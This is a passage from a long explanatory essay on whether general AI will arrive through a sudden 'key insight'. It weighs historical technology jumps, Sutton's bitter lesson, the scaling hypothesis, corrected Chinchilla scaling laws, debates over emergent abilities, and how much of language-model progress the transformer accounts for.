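| New data points in AI Impacts' trends | 1.4% were large, robust jumps |
| Years in AI Impacts' trends | About 0.1% on average saw a large, robust jump |
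| Measures of how well a product does its main job | 2 of 6 had one of over ten years; none was large |
| AI Impacts' two AI trends | Neither had one of over ten years |

The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. A quarter of technologies may jump at some time in their history, but in the key insight argument, the jump comes at a particular point, as AI reaches general intelligence. The chance per data point or per year is more relevant to that claim, and it is far lower. For AI, Sempere raises his figures to a 30% chance of a large and robust jump at some time and, if there is one, a chance of about 2% a year. He says he based this adjustment on forecasting experience rather than a principled method.

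The number of jumps also varied with what was measured. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 in all the other trends. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying hardest to improve, but only six of the trends measured main performance, which is a very small sample.

Rohin Shah starts from a probability of about 5% for a sudden, extreme jump in AI, because such jumps are rare elsewhere. He would raise that estimate a great deal if general intelligence turned out to differ from present AI as fission differs from gunpowder, but he sees no sign that it does. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, objects to that starting point. He argues that someone who walks into a bookshop shouldn't doubt that it sells books just because most shops don't. Humans are the known example of general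 intelligence, and they took over the world, so he thinks the history of steam engines and telescopes adds little. Ngo replies that history is still evidence about the people doing the research. If great leaps of insight are rare, AGI is more likely to come by a path that doesn't need one.

A reader commenting on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* suggests that AI could be more like big ships and buildings than like lasers or nuclear weapons, because it will mostly be a larger version of something people already have. Ships and buildings have also jumped in size when somebody paid for a giant one. In 2020, a commenter on Sempere's essay estimated how large a jump that kind of spending could produce in AI. A secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might spend $1 trillion, 10,000 times the cost of the largest known AI projects, which was about $100 million.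 Because the largest training runs had been growing more than tenfold a year, the secret project would have been slightly less than four years ahead.

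## Do the bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis make a key insight unnecessary?

A secret trillion-dollar project would get ahead by doing more of what AI companies already do, without any new idea. Some researchers expect general AI to arrive similarly, through years of open and growing investment. They accept that intelligence has a simple core, but think researchers have already found it and only need to run it at a large enough scale.

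### Sutton's four cases

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, claims in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. If the available computation stayed fixed, adding human knowledge might be the only way to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better.

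He gives four cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. This dismayed the many researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess.
- **Go.** Researchers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search. About twenty years after chess, programs succeeded by combining large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.
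- **Speech.** In a 1970s competition funded by the American defence agency DARPA, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation won, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or features that people had designed. Modern neural networks build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and they work much better.

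Sutton says that in each case built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress stalled, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning. He thinks these are the two kinds of method that can use any amount of computation.

The four cases Sutton chose don't show how often the lesson holds, since he doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. The cases also relied more on human knowledge than they appear to. Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Kasparov, evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, and its builders adjusted many of them by hand.

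Sutton ends by saying that the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He therefore wants researchers to stop building in simple theories of space, objects or other agents, and to build only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. This view combines Hanson's belief that a capable mind has an enormous amount of content with Yudkowsky's belief that a short method can acquire it. But it doesn't imply that people already have all the methods they need. Sutton says that speech recognition improved when computation became plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use", and finding such a means could take a key insight.

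### Why predicting text might be enough

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a more specific claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. Branwen thought DeepMind held a weaker form, expecting to invent the right algorithms one by one and then make each of them very large. The weaker form leaves plenty of room for missing insights.

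To explain why text prediction could produce general ability, Branwen describes how a model improves as it learns. An untrained model needs 8 bits of information to specify each character of text. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together reduces it to less than 3. The model's sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, while people need about 0.7.

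The later improvements in prediction are tiny but require much more understanding. Branwen compares "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things" with the same sentence using "she". A model that always chose the right pronoun would save less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed. Remembering who is dead in a story, or that ice cream melts outside a freezer, saves even less. A model would have to get all of these right to predict text as well as a person.

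Scale matters because a network first learns whatever is easiest. It can memorise a few sums, but the internet contains so many that a general method is more compact than a list of answers, as in Yudkowsky's essay on addition. With enough data, training and capacity, the network does better by learning to add.

This argument shows that a perfect predictor of human text would have to understand a lot, but not that training would ever produce one. Branwen says it had never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. Training might need more text than exists, or abstraction might need an entirely different network design.

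GPT-3 changed his mind. It had 117 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-2, but almost the same design. When a user put a few examples before a question, it could often translate, unscramble words or do simple arithmetic without further training. OpenAI hadn't built in any mechanism for learning tasks from examples. Training cost roughly $5 million, and performance was still improving with size along the earlier trend.

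GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Branwen thought. He says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's prediction error, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, a unit 1.44 times as large. In nats, GPT-2's error is about 2.3, so the reduction was about a quarter. The two figures also come from different collections of text.

### What ten times more compute buys

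A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. If the model gave the correct token probability p, its error on that token is −ln p.
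- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and α determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how quickly that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for limited data.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations, because each parameter requires about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

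Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in equal proportion. Earlier work had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, so companies had been training huge models on too little text. The researchers tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on a wide range of tests than DeepMind's own Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but used similar compute.

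The conclusion was right, but the published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
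| β | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |

Hoffmann's team had rounded β too much, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio the team had used. The team also reported a margin of error so narrow that it would have required around 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes another check, in which the margin was more than forty times as wide but the results still showed that model size and data should grow together.

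With the corrected constants, before rounding, Chinchilla's loss is:

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.974

Now suppose its developers had ten times as much compute. They would multiply both N and D by √10, or about 3.16, giving 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss would be:

1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 ≈ 1.921

Ten times the compute reduces the total loss by less than 3%, but removes about a third of the part that developers can reduce. The model's typical probability for the correct token (its geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. These gains multiply over a passage, so the larger model gives 100 tokens of real text about 190 times the probability that the smaller model does.

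The formula also gives an estimate, in compute, of the value of discovering that models needed more data. Gopher's predicted loss is 2.000, and a model with a better balance of size and data could reach that loss with about half the compute. This was a real insight that many well-funded researchers had missed, but it helped only about as much as doubling the compute.

If progress follows such a law, developers can predict it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A sudden drop in loss would require a sudden rise in spending, and data centres are hard to build unnoticed. On this view, a weaker version of general AI will always exist first, because somebody will have trained a smaller model by the same method.

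### Do abilities appear suddenly?

People care about what a model can do, which its loss doesn't directly measure. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and he didn't know what a further drop in loss would bring.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper collects cases in which performance stayed close to the level of random guessing as models grew, then rose sharply.

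| Ability | Model | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefit from step-by-step prompts on maths problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

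The last case is a small test of the key insight argument. GPT-3 did no better than chance on one version of this task. Its developers suggested that this might be because the network reads text in only one direction, and they proposed trying a design that reads in both. PaLM, which also read in one direction, later did better than chance because it was larger, so the new design wasn't needed to beat chance.

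Many of the jumps may come from how researchers score the tests, which can make a model's steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is correct. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time will get the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. At 80% per token, it will succeed 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities can seem to emerge suddenly because of how they are scored. They found that over 92% of the reported cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, involved just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition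 networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they got larger, even while their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that harsh scoring of long answers couldn't explain the jumps on tasks where a model only has to choose from a few options.

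Other researchers have found jumps that remain under gentler scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two large sets of exam questions to test models at different stages of training. Accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and a measure of error, began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives an example with a clear mechanism, in which a network can't solve a retrieval task at all unless it has enough layers. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together.

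So better scoring removes many of the jumps, but probably not all, and it doesn't remove their practical effect. If a job needs an entirely correct answer, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. For example, a bank can't use a program that gets only most of the digits in each sum right, however smoothly it has been improving.

If abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, a jump could happen without a key insight, even if the scaling law is smooth. But the highest compute threshold in the table is about 28,000 times the lowest, so separate jumps at these thresholds would add up to fairly gradual progress. General ability would jump only if many abilities appeared at about the same scale, or if one of them improved most of the others.

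There was also a real possibility that lower loss would bring no new abilities. The sceptical *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that GPT-3's successors wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. They would get better at writing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. That forecast now looks wrong, although later systems were also trained in new ways, so scale alone doesn't explain all of their improvement.

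### Was "it scales" the missing insight?

The discovery that scaling works has some features of a key insight. Branwen describes OpenAI as a startup betting on an important truth that others didn't believe. Google Brain and DeepMind had the people, money and hardware to build GPT-3 first, but he thinks they lacked the conviction. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, who said that the ideas for deep learning already existed, but that people had lacked data, compute and the belief that combining them would work.

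After OpenAI published the results, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reports, the consensus was that GPT-3 was a disappointing paper, because a model over a hundred times as large had brought only moderate gains on standard tests. That reaction fits the claim that most people had missed something important, but it fits the claim of a sudden jump much less well, because experts found the first model built on the insight so weak. Useful products followed over several years, as companies spent more.

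The discovery that AI performance improves with scale is also about where to spend money rather than an algorithmic idea. It made existing algorithms more valuable without replacing them. Someone could count it as the key insight, since it was true and neglected, but finding it didn't produce AGI within months.

### A law about one kind of model

Hoffmann's constants describe transformers trained to predict text, the networks that underlie today's language models. A different method could have different constants, which nobody can work out from the old data. Even for transformers, Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in the results where the formula gives a straight line, so projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones.

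With the corrected constants, halving the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss would take about 50 times as much compute. A method that reached the same loss at Chinchilla's scale but had exponents twice as large would need only about 7 times as much to halve it, and its advantage would keep growing with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues encourage researchers to look for methods with larger exponents. A long record of smooth progress under the old method is therefore weak evidence about whether such a method exists.

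The formula's limit E also depends on the task. A model that predicts human writing perfectly has no loss left to remove, but people may want AI to discover things that nobody has written down. Better prediction might give it that ability, as Branwen hopes, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### Where the human effort goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argues that human ingenuity is still necessary but has moved elsewhere. People design convolution so that a network can recognise an object anywhere in an image. They also choose the network, assemble and label the data, plan the training and design special chips. Brooks wants researchers to count all the resources a method uses, including this human work and the energy.

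Brooks's best example is a network that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they see an object's colour correctly in different kinds of light. The network hadn't learned this from tens of millions of images. Developers could add images that teach it, but Brooks says this would be just another way to build in human knowledge.

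Brooks is right that the work moved, and Sutton's essay mentions convolution as something designers build in. But moving the work can also make it more valuable, because a better way to train networks can help with language, images and chess at once, while a rule about stop signs helps only with stop signs. His objection therefore supports the view that AI needs many human contributions more than it supports the view that AI needs one missing idea.

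Brooks also expected rising costs and slower improvement in chips to make ever-larger training runs unsustainable. Companies have since spent far more than he thought practical. This shows that a method can keep outperforming the alternatives while its total cost rises, though it doesn't prove the spending was efficient.

### Sutton on language models

Supporters of language models often cite the bitter lesson because these models replaced decades of hand-written grammar and dictionaries with one general learning method and a lot of compute. Skeptics cite it too, because the models learn from an immense collection of human knowledge. Sutton's essay supports both readings. He praised methods that scale with computation, as language models do, but he also warned against building in what people already know, and training on human knowledge does that.

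Sutton sides mostly with the doubters. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to imitate what people say rather than to predict what will happen in the world and pursue goals there. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be another example of the mistake he had described.

His position in 2026 is a little more generous. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They allowed an enormous increase in useful computation, but the internet is finite, and he expects reliance on human knowledge to hold them back. He considers them an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, which he puts at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", though he doesn't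 explain that estimate.

Many companies hope that computer-generated ("synthetic") data will make up for the shortage of human text. Sutton calls this a big mistake, because any simulated world is far simpler than the real one. His colleague Khurram Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. That is close to Brooks's objection, though Javed uses it to defend the bitter lesson. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, points out that some self-driving car companies trained their systems mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answers that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators, and he would like AI systems to do that themselves.

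Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning while people use them, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that language models fall short. But Sutton clearly reads his own essay on the bitter lesson as a guide to what kind of insight to look for. He says AI still needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation, and he thinks important insights are missing.

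### Scaling in 2026

Scaling hasn't stopped working. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Most leading researchers, including some who think another approach will eventually be necessary, expect more data and compute to keep improving the best models in the near future.

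But companies now also scale reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which the 2022 formula from Hoffmann's team doesn't cover. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding comes from this training. Companies also train many small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-token ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model with extra training is cheaper to run afterwards.

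The supply of text is starting to limit the original recipe. By one of Hoffmann's methods, a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 292 trillion. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Developers can reuse text, generate more or learn from other sources, but each option departs from the conditions under which Hoffmann's team fitted the law.

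The success of scaling most weakens the argument's third premise, that the other parts are worth little without the missing idea. If an idea is still missing, systems without it can already do a great deal of valuable work, so any jump would start from a much higher level than people imagined in 2008. But scaling also supports the fourth premise. Sutskever says that the age of scaling lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that AI is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". If he is right, whoever finds the next idea will already have enormous computers to run it on.

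## Was the transformer such an insight?

The transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3, Chinchilla and nearly all other large language models, is probably the best candidate for a key insight among the algorithmic ideas of the past decade. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translating between languages. It didn't produce AGI, but its history shows how quickly a very important idea can change what AI systems can do.

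### How attention works

Before 2017, most language systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a summary after each word. The summary has a fixed size, so details from early in a long text tend to get lost. A transformer instead keeps a separate list of numbers, called a vector, for every word. An operation called attention lets each word's vector draw information directly from the others.

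Take the sentence "The dog crossed the road because it was hungry". To handle "it", the network has to connect that word with "dog". It calculates three new vectors from each word's vector, using numbers that it learned in training:

- The query describes the information that would help in interpreting the word.
- The key describes the information that the word can supply.
- The value contains that information.

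The network compares the query for "it" with another word's key by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results, which gives their dot product. It divides each dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive weights that add up to 1. Finally, the network uses these weights to take an average of the values. For all the words at once, the formula is:

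Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per word. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key.

Here is the calculation for "it" with invented numbers, using only three of the other words. The query is (1, 2, 0, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
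| dog | (2, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.84 | (10, 0) |
| road | (2, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | (0, 10) |
| crossed | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |

The weighted average is about (8.4, 1.1), so the new vector for "it" contains mostly information from "dog".

The division by √d matters because dot products tend to get larger as vectors get more entries. If the entries vary independently with a variance of 1, a typical dot product is about √d in size, or 8 for the 64-entry keys in the 2017 model. Without the division, softmax would often give nearly all the weight to one word. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this made learning slow, because small adjustments to the network would hardly change the weights.

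Each layer of their model ran eight of these calculations side by side, so a word's vector could combine several kinds of information at once. A small network then processed each word's vector separately. Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so the researchers added numbers encoding each word's position to its vector.

A recurrent network can't process the thousandth word until it has processed the previous 999. A transformer layer doesn't have this constraint, so during training, when the whole text is already available, chips can work on every position at the same time. A mask hides the later words that the model is supposed to predict. When a transformer writes new text, it still has to produce one token after another. The disadvantage is that n words require n² comparisons, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. This is no problem for a sentence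 of 50 words. By the paper's formulas, with vectors of 512 entries, an attention layer needs only about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent one for a sentence of that length.

### The 2017 results

Translation researchers use a score called BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a machine's output matches human translations.

| System | English to German | English to French | Training operations |
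|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system, 2016 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ (German), 1.4 × 10²⁰ (French) |
| Best earlier single model | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹, 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Best earlier group of models | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹, 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The small transformer trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs and beat every earlier system at translating English into German, with less than a twentieth of the compute used for the previous record. The French result is less clear, because the paper's abstract and table give the large model a score of 41.8 but its discussion gives 41.0, which would put it slightly behind the best earlier group of models. Either way, it used about a fiftieth of that group's compute.

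These translation results are impressive, but they aren't enough to make the transformer a key insight. By definition, a key insight brings a large gain that nothing else could bring at a realistic cost. To cause the sudden jump that the argument predicts, the idea must also be new, and ability must rise quickly once somebody has it. The transformer does well on some of these four tests and badly on others.

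### Was it new?

Attention was about three years old when the transformer was published in 2017. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) modified a recurrent network that compressed a whole sentence into one vector before translating it. The modified network kept a vector for each word and took a new weighted average of those vectors before writing each word of the translation. The weights came from softmax, as they do in a transformer.

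Their English-to-French score rose from 17.8 to 26.8, with the largest gains on long sentences. That is a much bigger rise than the transformer's, but the system they improved was weak, and an older method that used stored phrases still scored 33.3. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) also reported a gain of 5 points from attention over systems that already used other known techniques.

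By 2017 researchers were also using attention to relate the words of a single text to each other. Vaswani and colleagues say that their version is the same as ordinary dot-product attention except for the division by √d. Their main contribution was the discovery that a translation system could work without recurrence. So the advance came partly from removing a component, and it was possible only because others had already made attention work.

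The transformer also relied on several other recent inventions, including shortcuts that carry information past a layer and a method, less than a year old, for keeping the numbers in a layer within a steady range. In the key insight argument, everything else has been ready for a long time when the insight arrives, but some of the transformer's parts had only just appeared.

### Did ability jump when it arrived?

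The transformer was a modest jump in translation. Between September 2016 and June 2017, the best single-model score for English to German rose from 24.6 to 26.0. The transformer added another 2.4 points, about fifteen months of progress at that rate. Two earlier results are a very poor basis for estimating the rate, but a jump equal to many years of progress seems unlikely.

The transformer brought no dramatic change in general ability for some time. OpenAI published GPT-3 almost three years after the transformer, and released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after it. GPT-3's training took about 13,000 times as many operations as the large translation model's. Much of the delay was the time it took to decide on, pay for and build larger models.

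Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, looked for a jump in the records of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They also compared the rate of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017, but the rate changed little at the other dates, and they concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. The transformer appeared in June 2017, which may explain the exception, but if it had caused a lasting acceleration, the comparison for 2018 should show one too.

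Ho and colleagues also compared a 2016 model with a 2018 transformer and estimated that about 79% of the improvement came from the transformer's greater size and 21% from better algorithms.

### How large was the gain?

Whether the transformer was such an insight depends on the length of the text and the size of the model. The transformer is usually compared with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and forgets. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained both designs on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later tokens, which had more text before them to use.

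Researchers often express such differences as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate they found, or about 20% of the gains from algorithms over nine years. They didn't control for the length of the text, and their method gave the transformer almost the same advantage at every scale.

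Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the advantage really stays the same. They trained LSTMs and modern transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results for each amount of compute, C. The lowest possible loss on their data was about 1.9, and the loss above that level was:

LSTM: 39.7/C^0.067

Transformer: 86.2/C^0.093

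The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives its compute-equivalent gain, where C is the LSTM's compute:

gain ≈ C^0.28/4,200

This advantage is about 7-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, 26-fold at 10¹⁸, 94-fold at 10²⁰ and 340-fold at 10²², so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain at the compute levels of 2017 and a 352-fold gain at those of 2023, even with transformers trained on too little data because their developers followed Kaplan's advice.

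They then divided up the efficiency gains they could account for at 2023 levels of compute, which total a factor of about 3,360. Because separate gains multiply, each share is measured as a fraction of the logarithm of that factor.

| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance of size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

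The estimates of 20% and 72% differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, a 2023 model benefits more from it than a 2018 model does. A method that treats the advantage as nearly constant will attribute that growth to later inventions.

The 72% is a long extrapolation, however. None of the models in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure is for training runs thousands of times larger. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can move the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 36,000, even if the curves still match the results at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for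 most of the progress in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### Could something else have replaced it?

An ordinary LSTM couldn't have done this with so little compute, if these estimates are even roughly right. But several newer designs compete with the transformer, and most of them return to the fixed-size summary that recurrent networks use. They include state-space models, newer kinds of LSTM and *linear attention*, which needs compute in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

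*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM models consistently reached a lower loss for the same compute. The comparison comes from the Austrian university where xLSTM originated, and loss isn't the only measure of a model, but the result makes it hard to argue that good text prediction requires a transformer.

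Average loss can hide a weakness of fixed-size summaries. According to *HydraHead* (2026), models that use only linear attention still have trouble finding details from much earlier in a text and copying passages exactly. Many developers therefore build hybrids, in which most layers use linear attention and a few keep full attention. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that the full-attention layers preserve the ability to find information in long texts, while the rest save computation.

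In *Every Attention Matters* (2025), hybrid models with one full-attention layer in every five or eight had a lower loss than pure transformers across the fitted range of compute. Companies already use hybrids in models such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear. Yet the full-attention layers may be hard to remove completely. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives a mathematical result in which even exponentially more linear layers do little to make up for missing full ones.

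So the transformer as a whole seems replaceable, but some direct way of looking back at earlier text may not be. The newer designs came after the transformer, when researchers knew what to aim for, and they borrow a lot from it. That makes them weaker evidence that researchers would have found an equally good alternative in 2017.

### One simple idea or years of small improvements?

Yudkowsky has cited transformers as the key to text prediction, and studies of efficiency give this view considerable support. The formula fits on one line, and the switch to transformers may account for more of the measured progress than everything else combined. Most of the later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested each saved less than half of the compute, and the gains overlapped. In a small model, multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement,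 but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

The reply is that the transformer was a simple idea that needed years of small improvements before it was very useful. The original paper describes how one researcher built, tuned and evaluated "countless model variants", while others wrote new software to make the experiments faster. Many later refinements made training more reliable without saving many operations, and others reduced the time and energy it took. Teaching a model to follow instructions made it far more useful without making its original training more efficient. Studies that count only operations capture little or none of this progress.

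They can also give too little credit to data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 analysis by Patel and Han, compares the improvements in model design between GPT-2 and a recent open model, OLMo-2, with the improvements in training text over roughly the same years. Better text contributed more, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so their comparison covers only later progress and doesn't show that the transformer itself contributed less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two explanations, suggesting that most of what people call algorithmic progress may have come from better data and from scaling up a handful of changes whose benefits grow with compute.

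Some of the smaller changes may belong in that handful. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2 from *mixture-of-experts* models, which run only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites other estimates of 7 and 20, with gains that grow with compute.

The evidence therefore suggests that a few ideas can supply most of the gain from algorithms, which favours Yudkowsky, but that the systems built on them improve gradually over several years, which favours Christiano.

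### How a growing gain affects the prediction of a jump

An idea whose advantage grows with compute can look modest at first. Somebody comparing transformers and LSTMs at 10¹⁶ operations would have found a useful saving in compute, but no obvious sign that it would grow to a factor of hundreds. If we extend the two fitted curves downwards, they cross at about 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would do better. That is well outside the range of the experiments, but in other tests researchers have found that older designs can be more efficient at small scales.

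The growth can also look like constant invention. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in how much compute they use. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

Progress from the transformer was more gradual because people found the idea before they had the computers to get the most out of it. A later discovery would have been more sudden. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, the first large one would have been equivalent to using 352 times more compute, all at once. The compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so that equals roughly four years of growth. This would have been a serious shock, but smaller than the ten-year jump that AI Impacts treats as a large discontinuity.

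The discovery would look much bigger if it were compared only with other improvements in algorithms. The estimates from Gundlach and colleagues imply a less than tenfold gain between 2012 and 2023 without the transformer. At that rate, a 352-fold gain would take almost thirty years. But AI ability depends on compute as well as algorithms, so the smaller figure is a better guide to how surprised people would have been.

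Forethought argues that such an idea would be hard to overlook for so long. As computers get larger, its advantage becomes easier to see, even for people who build it badly. In Forethought's example, a poor first attempt at a transformer in 2026 might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but researchers would still notice.

Gundlach and colleagues point to a harder case, an idea that does worse than existing methods in every small experiment and better only at a scale few people can afford. Researchers might reject it many times. But if its advantage grows smoothly with scale, the new method will be only slightly better than the old one just past the scale where it catches up. A big jump would require companies to be working far beyond that scale already when somebody first tries the idea at full size.

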